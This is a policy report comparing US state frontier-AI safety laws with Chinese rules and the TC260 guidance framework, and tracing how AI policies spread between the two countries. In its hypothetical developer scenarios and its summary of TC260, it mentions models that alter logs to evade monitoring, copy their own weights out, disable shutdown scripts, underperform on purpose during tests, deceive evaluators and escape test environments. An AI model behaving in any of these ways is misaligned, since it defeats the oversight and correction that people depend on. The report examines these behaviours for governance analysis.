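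The most consequential difference may be a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which the large developers fund. The office can write rules to carry out the act and can consider further reporting and publication requirements. California's legislature would generally have to pass a new law to do the same.

The RAISE Act covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that California's SB 53 is not expressly limited to developers based in the state and may apply beyond it. Neither law exempts foreign companies, so a Chinese developer that offered a large enough model to New Yorkers would have the same duties as OpenAI.

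Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
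| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Own whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

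### Outside audits

Legislators in California and New York also considered requiring outside audits. According to CSIS, California's SB 53 gained an audit requirement in July 2025 but lost it before final passage, and a similar requirement in New York's RAISE Act was dropped after fierce opposition. Illinois kept its version of the audit requirement.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the text of the bill before the governor signed it), neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

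The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law's requirements for its framework and disclosures. It does not have to test the model or judge whether the framework is strict enough, so a company with modest promises and good records could pass. The audit is still valuable, because without it the state would depend mostly on the developer's own account and on whistleblowers.

Newsom signed two more California AI bills on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, creates a framework for "independent verification organizations", private bodies that assess the risks of AI systems. The Government Operations Agency will oversee the framework from 1 January 2027, and participation is voluntary, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. An analysis for the California State Assembly, written before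 the final amendments, compared these bodies to "super-auditors" able to judge whether a system exceeds the legal minimum. AI safety groups supported the bill, and technology trade associations opposed it.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports. The June 2026 version of the bill on CalMatters gave the agency until 1 January 2029 to set up the registry. Neither law requires frontier developers to hire an auditor, but the two laws could make the Illinois requirement work better, since an annual audit is of little use if few people are competent to carry it out.

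### One developer's year

A hypothetical company in San Francisco has $2 billion in revenue and a chatbot that people use in California, New York and Illinois. In 2028, the first year in which every duty applies, it renews its Illinois disclosure statement at the start of January. Its New York statement, filed a year earlier, is valid until 2029 unless something material changes. The framework it wrote for California already covers the ten topics that New York and Illinois require, and the company has to review that framework at least once during the year.

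In the same month, it sends all three states a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risks from its own use of its models. It does so again in April, July and October.

In March the company finishes training a new model, and its engineers start using it to write code and run experiments. The company doesn't have to publish anything yet, because internal use is not deployment. But its framework must explain how it reviews risks before using a model extensively in-house. If the company committed in its framework to run a test at this point and skips it, it has broken the law, even though it hasn't released the model.

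The company releases the model in May. By release day, it must publish a report that describes the model's intended uses and restrictions, the tests for catastrophic risk and their results in summary, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can include this in the technical document that developers usually publish with a new model. Illinois calls for the summaries to be in a machine-readable format. The company may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and keep the full version for five years.

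Suppose a developer's engineers discover that a model has been altering its own activity logs to hide actions that its monitoring system would have blocked. Nobody was testing for this behaviour, and the team concludes that it raises the risk of a catastrophe. The company has 72 hours to report it to New York and Illinois, and 15 days to report it to California. If managers decide not to report it, a safety engineer can go to the Attorney General in California or Illinois with legal protection.

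Suppose instead that the engineers catch the model copying its weights to an outside server, and it has not deceived or injured anyone. This would alarm most safety researchers, but the company could argue that no state requires it to report the incident.

The auditor arrives in the autumn and delivers its report on 1 December, so the company must publish the summary and redacted copy by 31 December. If the company had hidden the August incident, the maximum fines for one first violation in each state would total $3 million, or 0.15 percent of its revenue, which is probably less than the damage to its reputation would cost.

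### Voluntary testing in Washington

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within the US Commerce Department, has voluntary agreements with developers to evaluate new models before release. It began with OpenAI and Anthropic and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, according to CSIS. The evaluations cover the models' capabilities, including dangerous ones, and their implications for national security.

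The White House briefly considered a stronger rule. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, then said the administration was studying an order under which such models would be released only "after they've been proven safe".

President Trump signed a much milder order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (AGORA, 2026), on 2 June. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies must also design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners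 receive them. An earlier draft set this period at 90 days.

The test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorize officials to require a licence, preclearance or permit, though Congress could still do so by statute.

For now the order provides no penalty for refusing to take part, but developers may still feel some pressure to join. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a note by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues from the law firm Skadden, warns that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning federal contracts or being chosen as trusted partners. It also suggests the scheme could become the basis for stricter federal oversight.

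The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary too, so it adds promises by companies but no legal duty.

The federal government has binding powers over AI. CSIS reports that on 12 June, ten days after the order, it issued an export control directive that blocked people who are not US citizens from using Mythos and another model, Fable. The directive does not require the developer to make the models safer.

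### The fight over pre-emption

Federal law overrides, or pre-empts, state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also pre-empt state law on a whole subject. SB 53 includes a clause under which the act does not apply wherever federal law pre-empts it.

In 2025 Congress debated a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation and dropped it. CSIS describes three later attempts by the administration to limit state laws. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended limiting federal AI funding for states with burdensome AI rules. An executive order in December created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a light national law that would displace existing and future state laws.

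An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force has to win in court, and cutting funds only pressures legislators. Neither prevented new laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act the same month as the order on litigation, and Illinois and California legislated the following summer. At the Illinois signing, Pritzker said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but were unwilling to, the Daily Herald reports. In September McNerney, who wrote SB 813, complained that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks.

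The main argument for pre-emption is that companies should not have to comply with differing state rules. This concern is reasonable for AI legislation in general, since states have introduced hundreds of bills on many subjects, but it is weak for the three frontier laws. They share their thresholds and most of their definitions, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets the ordinary deadline in all three states.

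The states have also prepared for a federal system. California and New York can let developers meet their incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. Illinois has a similar arrangement, but only for a federal system that also requires independent audits. CSIS suggests that Congress use the state laws as a blueprint. If it does, pre-emption could extend their duties nationwide. A federal law that displaced the state laws without imposing comparable duties would leave American developers with voluntary commitments.

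The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027, the same month the Congress elected in November 2026 takes office. Unless the outgoing Congress acts first, the new Congress will decide whether the laws stay in force.

### Who speaks for the United States?

The US Constitution forbids states from making treaties and requires them to get the consent of Congress for any other agreement with a foreign power. The governor of California therefore cannot promise China to keep SB 53 in force in return for a similar Chinese rule. Only the federal government can make such a promise, and its executive branch has been trying to remove state laws that it considers onerous.

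State law is a poor guide to the federal government's intentions. California passed SB 53 while the administration was campaigning against state AI rules, and presumably would have passed it under a president more friendly to such rules too. A Chinese official can therefore learn almost nothing from it about whether the president will restrain American developers.

The official can still learn what American companies have to do. Frontier developers sell their models nationwide and are unlikely to maintain a separate safety process for each state, so three state laws can set a national standard. If China mainly worries that an American company will lose control of a model, that company's duties matter more than the president's motives.

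The three statutes offer less reassurance about the American government. All three exclude its lawful activities from the definition of catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A Chinese military planner worried about how the Pentagon might use a frontier model would find no limits on that use in these laws.

Pre-emption could also cause a misunderstanding. Suppose China tightened its own rules partly because American developers had to follow SB 53, and Congress then overrode that law to reduce companies' paperwork. Chinese officials might think the United States was abandoning mutual restraint, while members of Congress might not know that China had been relying on the law.

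## Which frontier risks do both sets of rules cover, and how closely do they match?

The United States and China agree more closely on what the frontier risks are than on what developers must do about them. Documents from both countries name the same main risks: help with weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks and loss of control. In the United States, state laws on these risks bind the largest developers. China covers them most fully in the TC260 Framework, which is non-binding guidance. China's binding rules mostly require tests of the content of chatbots' answers.

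### Who writes the TC260 Framework

TC260 has published a new version of the Framework every September since 2024, during China's annual cybersecurity week. It works under the CAC's guidance and draws on state research bodies, universities and companies. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) lists Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors to version 2.0. The official announcement of version 3.0, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names one of the CAC's technical centres among the drafters.

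The Framework creates no legal duties. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls version 3.0 "not mandatory" but a benchmark, and says regulators may follow it when they oversee AI products. A developer that ignored it might therefore still have to explain itself to regulators.

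Sheehan and Singer conclude that the Framework's main readers are Chinese regulators, standards bodies and developers, although TC260 also publishes an official English translation. Their reasons are that TC260 launched version 2.0 at a domestic event, a week before the United Nations General Assembly would have offered a foreign audience, and that version 1.0 had already led to new Chinese standards. The audience matters because the Framework would be poor evidence of policy at home if Chinese officials had written it mainly to impress foreigners.

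### From version 1.0 to version 3.0

TC260 presented its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal. According to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, the framework had four parts, covering principles, risks, technical measures and safety guidelines.

Version 1.0 of TC260's framework sorted risks into inherent risks and application risks. Version 2.0 added derivative risks, and version 3.0 keeps all three classes. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology, such as false answers or hidden backdoors. Application risks, such as fraud and cyberattacks, arise when people use AI. Derivative risks are wider effects on society, from lost jobs to AI that escapes human control. TC260 pairs each class with technical countermeasures for developers and adds governance measures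 for officials and industry, such as laws, testing systems and shared databases of risks.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares version 1.0 of the framework to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual. Version 2.0 contained more than 30 measures, arranged by stage of work. For example, developers should be able to restore an earlier version of a model and check outside tools for weaknesses before deployment. Version 2.0 also introduced risk grading and covered open-weight models, employment and catastrophic risks in much more detail.

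TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) responds to the spread of AI agents and also covers robots and other machines through which AI acts on the physical world. One of its aims is to work towards agreed principles for handling catastrophic AI risks.

### What the Framework covers

**Weapons knowledge.** Version 2.0 lists the danger that people lose control over "knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons", in the English text that Sheehan and Singer quote. To keep terrorists from using AI to retrieve this knowledge, TC260 advises developers to leave sensitive data about such weapons out of training. California's SB 53 leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer. The Chinese advice especially suits open-weight models, because anyone who downloads a model can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, but teaching it knowledge it never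 had takes more work.

**Cyberattack.** In version 3.0, TC260 distinguishes between people who use AI to attack networks and agents that attack on their own. An agent with a legitimate task might break the rules, decide to attack and do so without being asked. In serious cases, this could cause widespread incidents without warning. SB 53 covers only autonomous attacks, and only if the potential harm is large enough.

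**Deceiving evaluators.** Version 3.0 lists 主动欺骗评测人员, "actively deceiving evaluators", among the ways a model can depart from expected behaviour. TC260 cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, or deliberately did worse once they detected a test. It also mentions models that broke out of a test environment and into outside systems to improve their scores. That description fits the July 2026 intrusion into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI agents, mentioned in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. American rules cover this risk only in part. In California, deception is a reportable incident only if it is aimed at escaping controls or monitoring, so a model that hid its knowledge of biology during a routine test might not count.

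**Self-improvement.** The preface to version 3.0 describes signs of 自我递归提升, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make themselves more capable and progress accelerates. TC260 asks whether humans might become unable to predict and control the speed and direction of development. The three American state laws have no separate category for self-improvement, although their rules on internal use would cover a research system that evaded oversight.

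**Loss of control.** Version 1.0 said future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. According to The Straits Times, version 2.0 added that this could happen after a sudden leap in intelligence. It also recommended "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations and said people should keep control of the final decision. In version 3.0, TC260 still treats escape from human control as a derivative risk, but it lists deception and unauthorised access to resources as inherent risks and gives examples that have already occurred.

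Unlike the American thresholds, TC260's risk grades depend on where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. A modest model that ran part of a power grid could rank high, yet fall outside the American state laws because its training took too little computation. A huge model used only inside its developer's laboratory would score low on breadth of use, but American rules would cover it if the developer were large enough. The two approaches may converge for the largest models, since the Framework also includes a reference point of about 10²⁶ operations, according to the GCSP article.

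The longest appendix to version 3.0 is a risk management framework for agents. It takes up nine of the 48 pages in the Chinese text, three times as many as the appendix on grading. The main text describes four places where an agent can go wrong: someone can steal its credentials or give it too many permissions, it can misunderstand its goal, an attacker can tamper with the tools it calls, and false information can corrupt its memory. These are mostly practical computer security problems, which Chinese regulators already know how to inspect.

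### The duties side by side

The US column below describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which bind large developers unless otherwise noted. The provisions in the Framework column are not binding.

| Subject | China: binding rules | China: TC260 Framework | US state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | No specific test; providers must stop illegal output they discover | Keep sensitive weapons data out of training (2.0) | Assess and manage the risk of expert-level help that could cause mass casualties |
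| Cyberattack | General network-security duties; no test of a model's hacking ability | Treat both AI-assisted and autonomous attacks as risks (3.0) | Assess and manage the risk of large attacks without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | No specific duty in force; mandatory agent standard in draft | Keep humans in charge and install circuit breakers (2.0) | Assess and manage the risk that a model evades control |
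| Testing before release | Security assessment and filing for many public services, judged mainly on 31 risks | Build a national safety assessment system (2.0) | Publish a summary of catastrophic-risk tests by release day; no official approval |
| Internal use | Exempt from the Interim Measures | Follow safety guidelines during research and development | Cover it in the safety framework and send risk summaries to the state |
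| Incident reports | Cybersecurity incidents, within one to four hours | Build systems for early warning and emergency response (3.0) | Deadlines from 72 hours (New York) to 15 days (California); 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Independent audit | No duty to hire an outside auditor for frontier risks | No duty; 3.0 notes that closed models are hard for outsiders to check | Every year in Illinois from 2028; optional in the other two |
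| Protection of model weights | General network-security duties | Treat theft of weights as a risk (3.0) | Describe and follow measures to protect unreleased weights |
| Open-weight models | No separate rule; a public chatbot built on one may have to file | Assess how flaws spread to other models (2.0) | No separate rule; general duties apply |
| Numerical thresholds | No computation threshold; pass marks such as 90 percent acceptable answers | Grade by use, intelligence and scale | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue |

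China is stricter on some of these subjects. If an agent breaks out of a test and damages another company's network, a Chinese developer may have only four hours to report the incident. An American developer might not have to report it to any US state if nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive anyone. The recommendation on circuit breakers also goes further than the state laws, none of which requires a shutdown mechanism.

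Neither country's rules deal well with open-weight models. TC260 observes that users can remove the safeguards from such a model and that its developer cannot repair every copy. Version 2.0 of its framework responds by calling for stronger assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. American laws require developers to protect unreleased weights from theft, but this does not help once a developer has published its weights.

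### A model that can help make a biological weapon

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Its biologists discover that the model can guide someone with basic laboratory training through making a dangerous virus, including steps that published papers leave out. The company's obligations at that point depend on where it is.

In Hangzhou, the discovery creates no duty under the Interim Measures while the model stays inside the company. The Framework recommends removing the relevant data before training, but the company faces no penalty for ignoring that recommendation.

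Before opening a chatbot to the public, a company has to pass a safety assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The required list of 31 risks does not include help with weapons, so testers could follow it without asking about viruses. They might include such questions among those the chatbot should refuse, but it needs to refuse only 95 percent of a sample of 300, so it could answer 15 questions about making a virus and still pass.

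An official who knew what the biologists had found could well hold up the filing. AI Safety in China reported in September 2026 that the CAC had already flagged risks from combining AI and biology. But the test standard does not require the company to report such a finding. If the company published the model's weights without running a chatbot, it might not have to file at all, because the Interim Measures cover only services.

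In San Francisco, the company must have a safety framework that explains how it identifies catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model helps someone with a biological weapon. It must assess that risk and apply safeguards as the framework describes, and it must include internal use in its reports to the state. If it promised not to release a model that poses this risk until the safeguards passed a certain test, it could be penalized up to $1 million for releasing the model early.

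A vaguer promise would leave the company more freedom. If its framework said only that managers would weigh benefits against risks, the company could publish a summary of the test results and release the model. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have required developers to hold back high-risk models, but CSIS reports that the final text dropped this requirement. CSIS also says that Anthropic chose to restrict its Mythos model when no authority could have forced it to.

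Smaller companies and models receive less scrutiny. The San Francisco company would not need a safety framework if its revenue were $400 million. If its model were trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, it would fall below the threshold of all three state laws, although it might be just as good at biology.

American rules require the large company to look for the danger and disclose something about it, but do not forbid the release. Chinese officials can block the chatbot, but no binding rule requires the company to test for this danger. If the Hangzhou company offered its model to New Yorkers from 2027, New York would require it to carry out an assessment that Chinese law does not.

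### What researchers found when they compared the documents

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues compared 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, in their original languages. In April 2024, they collected government policies, company white papers and technical reports on models. They read each document line by line and labelled passages by risk and governance method, using categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI laws. This produced 241 Chinese passages and 189 American ones.

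For each category, two researchers independently judged how closely the countries agreed, then settled any disagreements by discussion. "Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" meant some agreement with important differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence pointed to different views or priorities. The researchers did not calculate a statistical measure of how well their own judgements matched.

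| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Transparency to users; reliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting interested groups |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; cybersecurity; robustness; bias; explainability | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

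Dangerous capabilities, the category closest to frontier risk, got only a moderate rating, although the researchers saw quite strong overlap on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The two countries framed these weapons differently. The Chinese think tank CAICT tested for hazardous chemicals as a form of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order treated the risk as how much AI would add to what someone could already do with the internet. A chatbot that repeated a recipe from a public website would fail a strict content test but add little danger in the American sense.

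On cybersecurity, Siddiqui and colleagues found common ground between American and Chinese documents on the theft of model weights and on AI that writes malware. The American documents discussed models that copy themselves or evade control far more often than the Chinese ones did. That gap has probably narrowed, since the researchers collected their documents five months before the first TC260 Framework came out.

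The study's American material is also dated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from federal executive documents, and President Trump has since rescinded the most important of these, Biden's order. The researchers left out state and provincial rules, so the study cannot show how Chinese rules compare with the three state laws. It is better evidence of similar worries among experts and officials in 2024 than of similar duties for developers now.

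The CSIS comparison, which runs to June 2026, covers the state laws but no Chinese rules. It examines nine frameworks: six American state bills (one of them long vetoed), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a proposal from Anthropic, and the Seoul commitments, which leading AI companies signed in May 2024. Four measures recur in all of them:

- the developer writes a safety framework;
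- it publishes the framework, often with parts blacked out;
- it assesses each model's dangerous capabilities;
- it takes steps to reduce the risks it finds.

CSIS calls this an emerging global baseline. Almost all the frameworks also require security for models and their weights. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan congressional draft from June 2026, includes the same four measures and would override state laws on AI development for three years.

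The comparison includes no Chinese law, so calling it "global" overstates its scope. Its closest link to China is the Seoul commitments, which the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed, as Siddiqui and colleagues mention. China's binding rules include versions of two of the four measures. They require providers to assess their services and reduce the risks they find, but both requirements mainly concern content. Chinese developers have no general duty to write or publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks.

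CSIS found that risk assessment and publication are central to American and European frameworks, but Siddiqui and colleagues rated US-Chinese overlap on risk assessments and disclosure as weak. The two comparisons use different documents and definitions, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. Together they suggest that Chinese and American officials can agree on a list of dangers while disagreeing about how a developer should prove that it has dealt with them.

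### Can guidance count as convergence?

On paper, both sets of rules now cover shared dangers. Brian Tse of Concordia AI says in Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ over how to frame and rank them. The rules match much less closely in legal force, because the Chinese text that most resembles SB 53 is not binding.

The Chinese framework may well have practical effects, because China often turns guidance into technical standards quickly. Four months after version 1.0 came out, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some standards on labelling AI-generated content were in effect within nine months of that plan. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard on risk grading. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into standards much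 faster than the United States, which has a comparable federal risk management framework.

Senior officials have also taken up the Framework's themes. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control", The Straits Times reports. On 1 September, Wang Lihong of the CAC urged particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, according to Outlook India. These statements make regulators more likely to act on the guidance, but they do not set requirements for developers.

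But drafters can also drop frontier risks while writing a standard. TC260's 2024 technical document covered chemical and biological weapons, but the 2025 national standard did not, and Siddiqui and colleagues noticed that a later draft had removed them. The labelling standards, an early success for the Framework, deal with AI-generated content, which Chinese regulators were already keen to control. Sheehan and Singer judge that China has so far made binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content, and that the government still gives development more weight than risk.

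American law also has a weakness, because it binds developers largely to promises they write themselves. A weak promise with legal force may restrain a company less than firm guidance from a Chinese regulator that can refuse its filing. Still, American law requires the company to at least address each of the named catastrophic risks. The two countries have therefore converged on which risks concern them, but only weakly on what they enforce.

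The draft standard on agents could bring the two sets of rules closer on loss of control, because it would be mandatory, but it would not necessarily do so on biological weapons. Outlook India's report on the agent standard mentions no similar standard for weapons, so the model in the Hangzhou laboratory could still reach the public without a required test for what the laboratory's biologists found.

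## Why do the two countries' rules resemble each other?

American and Chinese rules resemble each other for several reasons. Chinese experts adopted company safety frameworks after American companies introduced them, and the idea of a national AI safety institute after the British and American governments did. China's filing system and emergency procedures grew out of older Chinese institutions. On AI agents, Chinese officials were reacting to failures in both countries. Chinese influence on American policy is harder to find, and in the clearest case it led to less testing.

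### Four ways a policy can spread

Political scientists call the spread of policies between governments "policy diffusion" and usually distinguish four mechanisms. In learning, officials study what a policy achieved elsewhere and adopt it because it seems to work. In imitation, they copy a government they admire or want to resemble, whether or not they know the results. In competition, they match or undercut a rival to avoid losing business or influence. In coercion, a stronger government pushes another to adopt a policy through threats, sanctions or conditions on aid.

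Two governments can also reach the same policy separately when they face the same problem. If chatbots begin to give useful answers about pathogens, officials in Washington and Beijing may both worry without reading each other's rules.

Each explanation predicts something different about when a rule appears, how its drafters word it, what they cite and which way the influence runs.

| Explanation | Timing | Wording | Citations | Direction |
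|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | After the policy has produced results abroad | Adapted to local problems | Foreign research and experience | From the more experienced country |
| Imitation | Soon after a prominent model appears | Same names and forms, perhaps with less substance | Prestigious foreign models | From the country with higher standing |
| Competition | After a rival gains ground | Matches or undercuts the rival's rule | The rival's costs and advantages | Either way |
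| Coercion | After a threat or an offer | Close to what the stronger side demanded | The demand or agreement | From the stronger country |
| Separate response | After a shared event or technical advance | Same dangers, different legal forms | Incidents and technical research | None |

Citations are the least reliable of these clues in China, where a document that cites no foreign source may still have one. Singer (2025) observes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that a basic policy idea needs distinctively Chinese roots to stay legitimate there. China therefore often launches a domestic version of an idea, in the Communist Party's vocabulary, before it joins the international one. For example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks from a summit in Britain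 in November 2023.

New York's RAISE Act openly copies California's definitions almost word for word. China's binding rules and the TC260 Framework are much less similar to any American law.

### Company promises, from Seoul to Beijing

The best evidence of borrowing is a set of promises by Chinese companies that can be traced back to an American one. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first company safety framework, developed with the testing organisation METR. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe the general form as an "if-then" commitment: if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain safeguards in place.

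In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments took this idea to the AI summit in Seoul. Companies there promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to explain what they would do if a model reached one. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The organisers had approached Chinese companies beforehand, but Zhipu AI was the only one of them to sign in Seoul.

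Seven months later, in December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, signed their own Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium that China's industry ministry guides, organised the commitments.

Singer compared the two sets of commitments and found similar promises and some identical language. Both groups of companies promise to look for severe threats by attacking their own models, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to organise themselves for security. The identical phrases are hard to explain as coincidence, and Singer sees good reason to believe that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one.

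However, the Chinese commitments omit red lines, the levels of risk that a company should never let a model exceed, which are central to the Seoul commitments. Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted AI to drive economic growth. The Chinese commitments go further than the Seoul ones on the security of data and critical infrastructure, and they cover open-source projects, in which Chinese companies are strong.

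Learning and imitation both fit this record. Companies had used safety frameworks for little more than a year, so there were few results to learn from, but the omissions suggest that the Chinese drafters chose what suited them. Coercion does not fit, because the Seoul organisers could only invite Chinese companies, and most did not join.

An update in July 2025 added five companies and a commitment by signatories to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues read the new wording as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse.

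Borrowed promises like these can later become binding rules in China. In 2019 and 2020, working groups in the same industry alliance made recommendations and drew up a voluntary pledge. Singer reports that these became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

### China's answer to the AI safety institutes

At the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that would study and test advanced models. China launched its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in February 2025 on the sidelines of a later summit in Paris.

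In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) reconstructed the institute's origins from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. They credit a small group of well-connected experts, including Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science; Xue Lan, who advises the State Council; and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Several had already joined Western scientists in public warnings about AI.

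The idea of a national AI safety institute took about fifteen months to spread to China. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, Chinese panellists responded warmly when the US-based researcher Max Tegmark raised the subject. The next month the Party leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, without specifying which risks it meant. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up institutions, each hoping that theirs would become the national institute.

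CnAISDA's founders openly called it "China's version of an AI Safety Institute". In their launch document, they refer to the work of institutes abroad on evaluation, research and standards. These areas largely match the functions the British institute set itself in 2023. The founders also call for early warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks.

The resemblance is mostly external. The British institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff, whereas in mid-2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no staff or budget of its own. It linked existing organisations, as the newer institutes in Canada, France and India do. Its main task was to represent China abroad, and its website existed only in English. Some of its members test models, but CnAISDA itself does not.

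CnAISDA has a foreign form without its main function, as we would expect from imitation. Singer and colleagues conclude that the government probably backed it mainly to gain a place in international discussions. The experts who built it seem to have had a different motive, since several had warned of catastrophic risks for years. They needed official support, and the government's wish for international standing helped them get it.

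### Red lines in Shanghai

In July 2025, Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institution, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework as a model for developers. It includes the red lines missing from the Chinese industry commitments, and covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. When a system approaches a "yellow line", the developer adds safeguards and oversight before continuing. If it crosses a "red line", the developer may have to restrict further work on it or withhold it from the public.

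The framework's design closely follows the Seoul commitments. To test whether a model lowers the barriers to making harmful biological agents, the framework recommends WMDP-Bio, a set of questions on hazardous biology, and LAB-Bench, which tests skills used in biological research. American research groups led the work on both. An analysis cited by Zhang and colleagues found that the laboratory's own evaluations were moving closer to American and British ones, even where the countries' regulations had not.

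The resemblance probably comes from learning, because the Shanghai researchers adopted working methods as well as a name. But the framework is voluntary, and its red lines are not a condition of filing with any Chinese regulator.

Chinese experts also study foreign rules and practice directly. In its November 2025 report on AI security, the state think tank CAICT referred to risk assessment frameworks from the European Union, Britain and major AI developers. In Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, the safety company Fangcun AI argues for independent testing by pointing out that OpenAI and Anthropic use outside evaluators. Fangcun does such testing itself, so it has a commercial reason to cite the American example.

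Some of the contact is face to face. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (鲁, 肖 and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua University report on AI misuse by terrorists and criminals published in March 2026, drew on talks with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, in Munich the month before. One chapter covers differences in how people understand the risk, so the contact had not produced agreement on everything.

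### What China already had

Some Chinese rules that look like American ones have entirely domestic origins. China's pre-launch filing requirement grew out of its control of online content. Its emergency planning for AI grew out of a national system that has dealt with natural disasters, accidents and epidemics since the early 2000s.

That system has four phases. In the prevention phase, officials reduce risks and make preparations, and in the monitoring phase they watch for signs of trouble and issue warnings. The response phase includes rescue work, and the recovery phase includes rebuilding. In February 2025 the government added AI security incidents to a list of dangers to monitor, which also includes earthquakes and infectious diseases. TC260 released draft guidelines applying the four phases to generative AI in December 2024 and issued the final version in September 2025. The guidelines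 sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, using categories from an existing Chinese cybersecurity standard.

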